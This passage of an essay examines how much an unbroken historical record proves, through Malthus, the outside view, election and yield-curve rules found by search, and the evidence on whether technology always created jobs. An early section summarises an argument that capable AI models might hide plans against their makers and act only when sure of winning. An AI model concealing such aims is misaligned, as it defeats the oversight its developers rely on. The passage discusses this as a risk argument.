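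However, the two explanations predict slightly different records. The Epistemologist himself considers a 50 percent chance that the scheme collapses within two years. If a fraud always ran that risk and an honest fund ran none, each two-year round of payments would double the odds of honesty. Someone who began 90 percent sure of fraud would be 36 percent sure after four rounds. The record is almost useless as evidence only if the fraud is safe from collapse in its early years, for example because enough new money is coming in.

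Yudkowsky draws a parallel with AI, where he thinks the danger is also delayed. In his account, early models are too weak to plan against people, later ones are clever enough to hide such plans, and a model acts on them only when it expects to win. If that is right, every model so far would behave well whether or not a later one turns on its makers. If instead each new model carried its own risk of disaster, a long run of harmless models would be evidence of safety. The disagreement is about how the risk is spread over time, which counting harmless models cannot settle.

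The best objection in the comments on the dialogue is that choosing a mechanism, the causal process behind the outcomes, also needs evidence. One reader argued that a real empiricist would look at Bankman's payments, but would also compare his returns with those of ordinary investments and note how often similar offers have turned out to be frauds. The suspicion of fraud then rests on a record too, and a better one than his payments alone. Another reader replied that choosing "people who offer such deals" over "Bankman's past investors" as the comparison group is itself a piece of theory. The response was that this choice is usually easy to make with common sense.

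This objection weakens the parallel with AI more than it weakens the point about funds. The Epistemologist can be confident about Bankman's fund because many similar schemes have collapsed and investigators have examined their books. No comparable record exists for superintelligences. The dialogue therefore gives little reason to believe any particular mechanism for AI, and pessimistic theories need testing as much as optimistic ones.

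Readers also complained that no serious person argues like the Spokesperson. One commenter offered *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a 2025 essay by Barnett and others, as an example of someone who does, but it makes a different argument. According to another commenter's summary, the essay argues that if AI systems had alien drives, their misbehaviour should mostly look alien, whereas it mostly looks human. That is an attempt to test a mechanism by its other consequences. That commenter thought the test was weaker than it seems, because an alien mind trying to persuade people would also use human language, and because some recorded misbehaviour is fairly strange.

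### Malthus and the end of a long pattern

The best-known historical pattern to have broken down is the link between wages and population. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed a third to a half of the population. Labour became scarce, and real wages had roughly doubled by the middle of the next century. As the population recovered in the 1500s, wages fell again. Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Good land is limited, so extra people produce less and less extra food. When wages rise, people marry earlier and fewer children die, so the population grows and pushes wages back down.

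Malthus described this pattern just as industrialisation was ending it. The population of England and Wales rose from about 9 million in 1801 to more than 32 million in 1901, and by then real wages were far higher than when he wrote.

Economic historians disagree about how firmly the Malthusian pattern held. Gregory Clark defends a strong version in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), in which living standards around the world showed no lasting rise before 1800. Esteban Nicolini's statistical study of England, published the same year, found that wages stopped affecting deaths during the seventeenth century and births before 1740. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, in *When Did Growth Begin?*, date the start of sustained productivity growth in England to about 1600. They also estimate that population affected wages so weakly that wages could stay away for long periods from the level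 to which they supposedly returned.

If the later studies are right, the mechanism was failing long before the outcome changed. Productivity and birth rates would have given some warning, but someone who followed only wages in 1790 would have seen little sign of a break, because by most estimates a labourer earned no more than his ancestors had in the fifteenth century. Five centuries of English wages also amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests, because they contain one great fall in population and one long recovery.

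Malthus's mistake shows that a mechanism can be real, well documented and still temporary. People sometimes cite it as proof that long patterns break when technology changes enough. As an argument about AI, this is weak because it rests on a single case, and in that case the break was welcome.

### The outside view

Forecasters have their own version of this dispute. In a 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished an inside view, which works from the details of the case, from an outside view, which works from statistics about similar cases. Kahneman had once been on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years.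 Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known all this when he made his own optimistic guess. People who have such statistics often don't use them, which is the strongest reason for consulting them deliberately.

The economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to AI in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about whether a single AI system could rapidly improve itself and overtake the rest of the world. He compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, after which economic growth sped up enormously, so he was not predicting that little would change. His best argument was that plausible new mechanisms are easy to invent, and we learn which ones work by testing them on familiar cases where the answer is known. No one had tested a theory of self-improving AI in this way.

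Yudkowsky gives two conditions for relying on the outside view. There must be only one defensible reference class, and the new case must resemble the cases in that class as closely as they resemble one another. Predicting when you will finish your holiday shopping meets both conditions, since this year's shopping is much like last year's. Predicting AI's effect on jobs fails the first, as the table of revolutions shows. Most of the disagreement is about whether it meets the second, because a machine that could do all human work would differ from electricity more than electricity differed from steam. Yudkowsky's argument is a strong reply to anyone who invokes "the outside view" to end a discussion. But the first condition is too strict as a general rule. Almost every forecast has several defensible classes, and a forecaster can try each of them and see how much the answers differ.

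Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to the phrase "outside view" in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He noted that people now apply it to trend lines, loose analogies, deference to experts and distrust of strange-sounding claims. The phrase originally meant finding a set of similar cases and counting their outcomes, and the evidence for that method does not automatically extend to the others. Some of them may work well, but each has to be justified separately. He recommended naming the specific method, so that a listener can see which part to dispute. Instead of "the outside view is that AI will create jobs", someone might say, "Employment recovered after steam, electricity and computing, I count those as three separate tests, and I think AI resembles them."

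## How easily can a search find a pattern with no exceptions?

Someone who says that employment recovered after steam, electricity and computing is reporting three successes. These are much weaker evidence if they were selected after the outcomes were known, and the rule of succession and the zero-failure bound both assume they were not. A search through enough candidate patterns with few enough cases will find a perfect record in pure noise.

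### The arithmetic

Take a pattern that gives a yes-or-no answer for each case and has nothing to do with the outcome, so that it is right half the time. It fits n cases in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ. Among k such patterns, the expected number that fit every case is

k / 2ⁿ

If the patterns are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them fits every case is

1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)ᵏ

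| Candidate patterns (k) | Cases (n) | Expected perfect fits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Anyone could list fifty traits of presidents in an afternoon. Each extra case halves the number of accidental fits, so a search that almost always finds a pattern with four cases rarely finds one with ten.

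Many historical patterns hold more often than a coin lands heads. A pattern that holds in 80 percent of cases has a 41 percent chance of holding in four out of four. Among fifty such patterns, about 20 would have perfect records, and each of those 20 would still have a one in five chance of failing next time.

A perfect fit found by searching is still some evidence of a real law. If one of the 50 candidates is a law that always holds and the other 49 are noise, about three of the 49 will also fit all four cases. A searcher who reports one of the perfect fits at random has a 31 percent chance of having found the law. That is far better than the 2 percent chance of picking it blind, but far below the 94 percent in the coin example, where there was only one hypothesis and it started with even odds.

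### Rules that held until they didn't

It is easy to find unbroken patterns in American presidential elections because there have been only about 60 of them and every candidate has many traits. In 2012 the webcomic xkcd published "Electoral Precedent", which gives one broken rule for each of the 56 elections from 1788 to 2008. For example, no left-handed president had won re-election until Ronald Reagan did, and no Democrat had won without Missouri until Barack Obama did. By 1996 the rule involves combat experience and the Scrabble value of the opponent's first name. The comic ends with two streaks that pointed to opposite winners in 2012. Tickets with alliterating names, such as Romney and Ryan, had never lost, and neither had nominees with a K in their first name. The hover text adds that no white man mentioned on Twitter had gone on to win, a streak of one election that Donald Trump broke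 in 2016 (explain xkcd, *Electoral Precedent*).

People took the Redskins rule slightly more seriously. Before the 2000 election, the sports statistician Steve Hirdt needed a talking point for a televised American football game. According to The Washington Times (2008), he leafed through a media guide and found a pattern that had held in all 15 presidential elections since 1940. The president's party had kept the White House whenever the Washington Redskins won their last home game before the election, and lost it whenever the team lost. The rule then correctly predicted the 2000 result but failed in 2004, when the team lost and George W. Bush was re-elected.

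Coin flips would match the results of 15 elections only about once in 33,000 attempts. Hirdt did not try 33,000 rules, but a great many journalists and fans look for such coincidences, and those who find nothing don't publicize their searches.

After the rule failed in 2004, Hirdt changed it to refer to the party that had won the previous popular vote, which Al Gore had won in 2000. The change made 2004 a success, and the newspaper could report an accuracy of "94 or 100 percent depending on how it's applied". The new version was right in 2008 and 2020 and wrong in 2012, 2016 and 2024, which is about as accurate as guessing.

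The inverted yield curve has a much better claim to be a real pattern. Investors usually earn more interest by lending to the US government for ten years than for three months, and the curve is inverted when the short-term rate is higher. Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*, reports that a recession followed each of the eight inversions between 1969 and 2020. He also gives a possible mechanism. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so an inversion removes the profit from new loans, and less lending slows the economy. The finance professor Campbell Harvey identified the signal in 1986, so he could not have fitted it to the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008, which by his account in ThinkAdvisor (2019) it went on to predict.

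The curve inverted again in November 2022 and stayed inverted until 2025, but no recession followed. Early in the inversion, Harvey told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that his indicator was "8 for 8", but that he had reasons to think it was giving a false signal this time.

For most such rules, nobody knows how many possible rules were considered, but US counties can be counted. Ballotpedia's *A recent history of presidential election bellwether counties* counts 3,143 counties and equivalents, of which 19 voted for the winner in all ten elections from 1980 to 2016. If every county had chosen by coin flip, about three would have done so. The excess suggests that the 19 had something in common, perhaps politics close to the national average. According to Good Morning America's *This US county has correctly picked every presidential winner since 1980*, 18 of them voted for Trump in 2020, when he lost.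 With coin flips, only nine or ten would have been wrong. The counties failed together, so their records were never 19 independent pieces of evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *America’s last presidential bellwether ends its winning streak* (2024) reported that the last of them, Clallam County in Washington State, chose Kamala Harris in 2024, when she lost.

| Rule | Cases before the first failure | First failure | Chance of failure beforehand (rule of succession) |
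|---|---|---|---|
| No Democrat wins without Missouri | 20 Democratic victories | 2008 | 4.5% |
| Redskins rule, original version | 16 elections | 2004 | 5.6% |
| Clallam County votes for the winner | 11 elections | 2024 | 7.7% |
| A recession follows an inverted yield curve | 8 inversions | 2022–25 | 10% |

These rules were chosen for the table because they failed, so the table cannot show how often such rules fail. Anyone who used it to argue that an unbroken record about AI must soon end would make the same mistake as Hirdt.

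### Following 97 predictors forward

A fair test has to start with patterns that looked good at the time, regardless of what happened to them later. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, ran such a test on the stock market. They collected 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do well, such as a company's size or its recent returns. For most of these, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. They compared the earnings in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

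| Period | Average return per month | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.582% | |
| After the data ended, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

(The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ a little from what the averages imply.)

McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as the most that selection and other statistical biases can explain, because some investors probably learned of the findings before publication and traded on them. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who acted on the published research. That part of the decline has no equivalent in the history of employment, because it is peculiar to markets, where people who hear of a profitable pattern tend to trade on it until the profit disappears.

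So about three quarters of the average return remained after the original data ended, much more than one would expect from the election rules. But the average study covered 323 months of returns on many shares, while the Quartz list has four automation waves. The test was also more forgiving, because a stock predictor can lose half its power and still be useful, while a single exception refutes a claim that something always happens.

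Searching without theory did surprisingly well in the same field. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2024), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, mined 29,000 accounting ratios and kept those that passed a common statistical threshold. These ratios performed about as well as predictors from peer-reviewed research, and both groups kept about half their predictive power after the original period. Predictors with a published explanation based on risk did worse than the others. With plenty of data, then, a search without theory can find real patterns, and a published explanation doesn't guarantee that a pattern will last.

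### The garden of forking paths

Choosing a test after seeing the data can have the same effect as searching through many tests. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a researcher who looks at the data and runs one sensible test, but would have chosen a different, equally sensible test if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken think this is far more common than "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. The researcher who ran one test can honestly deny having fished, but the chance of a false finding is still much higher than the single test implies.

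One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed evidence of extrasensory perception. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed where a picture would appear, and they beat chance for erotic pictures but not for others. Bem said he had this hypothesis in advance. Gelman and Loken accept that, but point out that many other results would have fit the same theory. Better scores in the second half of the session could have been explained by learning, and better scores in the first half by fatigue. Even a score significantly below chance on the erotic pictures could have been explained by arousal interfering with the students' powers.

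Claims about technology and jobs give a writer the same kind of choice. A writer who finds that total employment rose after some invention can stop there. If it had fallen, the same writer might reasonably have looked at the employment rate, wages, working hours or living standards, or allowed another decade for employment to recover. Five measures, three time spans and three ways of dividing history into waves give 45 versions of the claim, nearly as many as the 50 patterns in the first row of the search table. The versions overlap, so they offer fewer real chances than 45 independent patterns would, but the writer can benefit from the choice even without having compared them.

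Yield curve rules involve similar choices. Harvey's original work used three-month and five-year rates and required the inversion to last a full quarter, while the streak of eight is usually quoted for three-month and ten-year rates. Analysts also watch the gap between two-year and ten-year rates. If a rule sets no deadline for the recession, a long wait after an inversion doesn't count as a failure.

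Gelman and Loken think it is fair to criticise researchers for tests they never ran, because a conventional significance test depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. They concede that this is somewhat paradoxical. They also think it perfectly reasonable to refine a hypothesis after seeing the results, and say that the problem is small when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are accurate. Histories of technology seldom have big samples or accurate measurements. A writer can no longer choose definitions before knowing how the Industrial Revolution turned out, but can try all 45 versions and report how many hold.

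### Does it matter when someone proposed the pattern?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory earns more support from facts it predicts than from facts it accommodates. A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. (Some writers define prediction by whether the fact was already known.) William Whewell thought that a theory which predicts something surprising cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Maynard Keynes gives the most useful argument on Mill's side. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that their hypotheses deserve more trust because of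 that reason, not because of the timing.

Facts can be good evidence for a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. If someone draws a large number of tickets, finds that 30 percent are black and concludes that about 30 percent of the tickets in the urn are black, the data support that hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them.

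An example from Patrick Maher supports the opposite conclusion. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about toss 100. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are overwhelming evidence of a reliable method, while reciting known results only shows a good memory.

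Most philosophers who defend prediction now claim only that it matters as a sign of something else. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger of accommodation is overfitting, which means adjusting a theory so closely to past data that it captures accidents as well as the real pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie builds her theory from all of it, while Penny builds hers from only part of it and then accurately predicts the rest. If we can inspect both theories, we can measure how well each fits and subtract a penalty for every adjustable part, so it doesn't matter who predicted what. If we can't, Penny's success is a reason to think she didn't overfit.

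Readers of historical arguments usually see the pattern a writer settled on but not the ones the writer discarded. Keynes may be right that proposing a pattern before examining the evidence has no value in itself, but for these readers the timing is often the best available clue to how much the writer searched.

Economists' attempts to repair the yield-curve rule show how hard it can be to judge a rule that has been adjusted to fit known results. *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) fits a standard model to data from 1960 to 2018. The model caught every recession in that period but also falsely signalled one for 2024. When refitted to all the data, it missed three earlier recessions and still gave the false alarm. *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (Econbrowser, 2026) describes a more successful repair by Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara.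 The false alarm disappeared when they added the debt service ratio, which is the share of borrowers' income that goes on interest and repayments.

Chinn and Ferrara knew the outcome for 2024 when they chose that ratio, and they had tried other variables that helped less. But Claudio Borio and colleagues had pointed to the ratio in 2020, before the rule failed. A version that Chinn and Ferrara fitted only to pre-2020 data also gives no false alarm for 2024. So their repair is much better than Hirdt's, which he had no reason to make except to save his rule, but only future inversions can test it properly.

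A successful prediction can also come from a search. If 50 people each call four coin tosses in advance, about three of them will get all four right. Someone who introduces one of those three as a forecaster with a perfect record has searched among people instead of patterns. Maher's example avoids this because no crowd is large enough to make it likely that someone in it would guess 99 tosses correctly by luck.

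### The coffee argument

Often the record is a single example. In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an argument from a social-media thread that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless, so AI will be harmless too. He finds it baffling that intelligent people make this argument, since everyone already knew that some past fears were mistaken. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He adds that coffee is a poor example, because the rulers who opposed coffee houses feared they would lead to revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

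Alexander uses the war in Ukraine to explain when an example counts as evidence. Suppose a hundred factors matter in a war, and someone says Russia has good tanks. If the speaker was looking for points in Russia's favour, we learn only that Russia is ahead on at least one factor, which we could have guessed. If the speaker came across this fact by chance, it is more like a random sample, and we should think a Russian victory slightly more likely.

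Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 90 percent or 50 percent of past alarms were false. If one past alarm is drawn at random and turns out to be false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the reader should be 64 percent confident in the higher figure. If four are drawn at random and all turn out to be false, this rises to 91 percent. But someone who searches a hundred past alarms for false ones is practically certain to find four under either view, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the reader should stay at 50 percent.

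Alexander doubts that even a random example would mean much for AI, where there is more direct evidence. He grants that the coffee example may be meant more charitably, as a reminder of many other panics that came to nothing. He replies that this argument works only if needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, which nobody has shown. He admits that demanding such proof every time would rule out most ordinary argument.

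Saying that a pattern has no exceptions claims more than giving an example of it, and critics can test the claim by looking for an exception. If people who wanted to find one searched hard while the definition stayed the same, and found nothing, that is much better evidence than a list compiled by supporters.

Alexander then applies the same criticism to an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now concedes that it has the same form as the coffee argument. It refutes someone who is completely certain, but few people are, and Russell chose the story because it suited his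 point. To learn how often experts wrongly call something impossible, one would also have to count the cases where they were right, such as perpetual motion machines.

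## Has technology always created new jobs?

The claim that technology has always created new jobs can mean at least four things:

1. The total number of jobs rose.
2. The share of adults in work held up.
3. Wages rose in line with productivity, which is the amount each worker produces.
4. Workers who lost their jobs to machines found comparable work.

The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

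### Jobs and the share of adults in work

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) gives a strong version of the optimistic case. Between 1760 and 1860, the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million. Today, in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the share of working-age people with a job keeps breaking records, and unemployment is just 5 percent. The newspaper concludes that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, though not impossible.

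American farming is the most familiar example. About 41 percent of American workers worked in agriculture in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000, when unemployment was only 4 percent. Unemployment passed 20 percent in the early 1930s and stayed high for most of that decade, but economists mostly blame a banking crisis and a collapse in spending rather than farm machinery. The move out of farming was also slow, averaging 0.4 percentage points a year, so much of it could happen as farmers retired and their children took other jobs.

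The total number of jobs can rise just because the population grows, and Britain's population nearly tripled between 1760 and 1860. The share of adults in work is a better test of the fear of mass unemployment. That share has held up well in rich countries over the long run, but the average can hide large groups whose employment fell. According to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. He thinks the mechanisation of spinning was probably an important reason.

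### Counting new kinds of work

If old jobs disappear and the share of people in work doesn't fall, other jobs must have replaced them. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured how many of these were new kinds of work. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and Census Bureau staff classify the answers using an index of about 30,000 occupational titles. The staff add new titles every decade as they come across them, so the researchers dated each title by comparing successive editions. "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

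In a 2022 version of the paper, Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that appeared after 1940. The figure is approximate because it relies on an index of job titles, which does not show how many people hold each one. A new title also does not always mean a new activity. People cared for fingernails long before a title for that work was added in 2000, and the researchers say that new work often consists of new expertise in an old activity, or of a niche that has grown. Titles can also enter the index late. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and inventors of aeroplanes in 1910, but "Airplane Designer" did not get its own entry until 1950.

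The researchers also asked which inventions led to new work. They compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of what it produces and one of the tasks its workers perform. A patent counts as augmentation if its text resembles the description of the output, because the invention may make that output better or more varied. It counts as automation if its text resembles the description of the tasks, and some patents count as both. For example, a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails was an augmentation patent for beauty workers, while a 1976 mail-processing machine was an automation patent for mail handlers.

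New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not predict new titles, and employment shrank in the occupations most exposed to them. Because inventors might focus on occupations that are already growing, the researchers repeated the analysis using only patents they could trace to breakthroughs two decades earlier. The results pointed the same way.

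These findings suggest that "technology creates jobs" is too simple. In the occupations where machines took over tasks, the new work came from other inventions and rising demand. Occupations with a lot of automation have also tended to have a lot of augmentation, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. However, the study compares occupations, so it can miss jobs that automation creates elsewhere, for instance by making goods cheaper and leaving customers with more to spend.

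The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. A factory worker who loses a job today may therefore find plenty of new work, but work that requires a degree or pays less. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced employment more since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation has not increased it more, but they say their measures are too rough to settle this.

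### Engels' pause

The most disputed test of the claim about wages is Britain, which industrialised first. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described factory owners growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him, and writers usually date it from about 1790 to 1840. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent and did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

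Allen blames industrialisation itself. New machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Owners invested their profits, and once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages began to rise with output. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which were tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846. On their account, the third claim still failed for a time, but machines were not the main reason.

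Crafts (2020) disputes Allen's numbers in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He argues that Allen's own method should give a 39 percent rise in output per worker, and newer data give 38 percent. The 12 percent rise in wages comes from an index by Charles Feinstein. With Allen's own cost-of-living index, the rise is 18 percent. Two other estimates of wage growth are much higher, one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf and the other by Gregory Clark, who defends the Malthusian account of earlier wages.

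| Estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | 46% |
| Output per worker (Crafts, newer data) | 38% |
| Real wages (Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real wages (Feinstein's pay data, Allen's cost of living) | 18% |
| Real wages (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wages (Clark) | 47% |

Output grew almost four times as much as wages in the first and third rows, but wages grew faster than output in the second and last. Respectable figures can therefore be found for either account. However, Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts, the main critic of the pause, sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates and so accepts low wage growth.

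Crafts's more important objection is that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate how income was divided between workers and owners. Suppose a mill pays the same money wage for twenty years while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The wage then buys twice as much cloth but no more bread. The worker cares about bread, but the division of income depends on the price of what the mill produces. Allen used the cost of living because annual figures for the price of British output did not yet exist. When Crafts used the newer output prices, he found that wages kept up with output per worker over the medium term. Labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 percent. Profits still took a growing share, but the increase came out of landowners' rents.

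Allen had partly anticipated this. He also calculated the shares in current money, which avoids the problem, and found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But that calculation relied on older national income figures compiled by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, and Crafts thinks their growth estimates for the period are much too high.

Crafts has better data on the division of income, but the two are closer on living standards than the argument suggests. Even on Crafts's figures, the average worker's real wage rose by less than 12 percent in the 50 years to 1820. It then fell behind output, but had nearly caught up by 1850. Crafts thinks this was a good result, because the population was growing so fast that wages would have fallen by about a quarter if earlier patterns had held.

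This debate has since become one about AI. The Economist draws on Crafts to conclude that employers paid workers reasonably fairly, and that politicians, through war and tariffs, did more harm than machines. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, agrees that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to gain much, since the steam engine had few industrial uses at first. It adds that people should distrust anything Engels wrote because of what his followers did. This is a poor argument against the pause because Allen's figures do not depend on Engels. In the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor doubts that wage data can settle much. The data are patchy, and British workers at the time had no universal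 suffrage, legal unions or modern welfare state.

If Crafts is right, pessimists lose their favourite example of machines making owners rich at workers' expense. Optimists can't rely on the period either. He estimates that productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year in the 60 years after 1770, which would mean that early industrial Britain was never a test of what happens to workers when labour-saving technology spreads quickly through a whole economy.

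Factors other than technology can also cause a gap between wages and productivity. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth in the United States to deliberate policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining power. An exception to the third claim therefore shows that new technology does not guarantee higher wages, but not that technology held them down.

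### Spinners, weavers and bootmakers

Before the Industrial Revolution, spinning yarn by hand was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates that it employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the population, nearly all of them women and children. Many fitted it around seasonal farm work. Machines then raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and by the 1830s factories had entirely replaced hand spinning.

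Nobody collected national unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young toured England and recorded what work people did in each place. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes on topics including work for women. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. In Young's time only one of them had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work.

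Schneider's evidence doesn't show how many women lost work or for how long. Much else changed in those 60 years, including the size of the population, and parish officers may have had their own reasons to tell a commission on poor relief that work was scarce. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The new textile factories did not make up for that loss. In 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Some historians have suggested that the women preferred to stop working or found other work at home. J. H. Clapham, an early advocate of the second view, gave no evidence for it.

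The Economist writes that new technology has never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. If Schneider is right, that claim is false. He calls his case atypical, because few occupations have been so large and few machines have improved so much. It is also the largest case examined so far, and he chose it because of its outcome. It is a counterexample to "always", but it doesn't show how often such losses occur.

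Machine spinning at first created work for handloom weavers, because somebody had to weave the cheap yarn. Demand for weavers soared in the 1780s and their earnings rose (Allen, *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*). Then power looms spread and the price of cloth fell. Knowable Magazine reports that English handloom cotton weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. They had earned about twice as much as factory workers at the start of that period and earned a quarter less by the end, according to the Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology* (2026). Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) conclude that weavers' wages more than halved even after adjusting for changes in prices.

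In 1819, near the end of this collapse, the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Someone who had studied weavers in 1800 would have had good reason to agree, since the newest machines had made their trade prosperous. Whether a machine appears to have helped workers can therefore depend on the year in which the study ends.

Later in the nineteenth century, the mechanisation of British bootmaking destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000. But the people who lost the old jobs did not move into the new ones. A historian with only the totals would see a small decline, and could easily miss that most of the burden fell on one group and most of the benefit went to another.

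### The telephone operators

The clearest evidence on who adjusts to automation comes from the American telephone industry. In 1920, connecting calls by hand at a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, mechanised the exchanges serving more than half of the country's network. It usually converted each smaller city all at once but different cities at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare cities that had switched to dialling with similar cities that had not.

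After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs had made up only about 2 percent of employment in that age group at any one time. But turnover was high, so automation may have eliminated a potential first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of young women in the most affected age groups.

The young women who came of working age afterwards were just as likely to have jobs as those who had come of age before. More became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well, and some took lower-paid work, such as in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell significantly in these cities. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so at least some of the jobs were new in the sense that Autor and colleagues measure.

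The women who already worked as operators did worse. Many changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in later censuses. Ten years later, operators from cities that had automated were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce. AT&T had talked publicly about retraining, but Feigenbaum reports in Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* that very few of the displaced women were still in the telephone industry in other jobs.

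This one case is good evidence for the second claim and against the fourth. It is better evidence than a national trend because the comparison cities show roughly what would have happened without automation. But the cities that automated could adjust partly because employers elsewhere in the economy were still hiring. Recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and where the Great Depression had reduced demand. A comparison between cities cannot show how workers would fare if many occupations in every city were automated at once.

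### What national totals leave out

Economic historians have complained that the debate about AI skips over cases like these. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, reviewed popular books and policy reports on automation. In a typical historical chapter, inventions transform Britain, some workers lose their jobs, new jobs appear, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most people are better off. A British commission on the future of work wrote that the past is almost always the best guide to the future, but it gave only three short paragraphs to everything since the seventeenth century. In the May 2023 London School of Economics version, Schneider and Vipond say that these simple histories give an "overly optimistic" picture. In the CESifo version that November, they say more cautiously that such histories narrow and distort expectations.

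They are right about the missing cases, but they accept that over the past two centuries technology created more jobs than it destroyed overall. Pessimists, too, have simplified British history by quoting the most dramatic figures for Engels' pause without mentioning the rival estimates.

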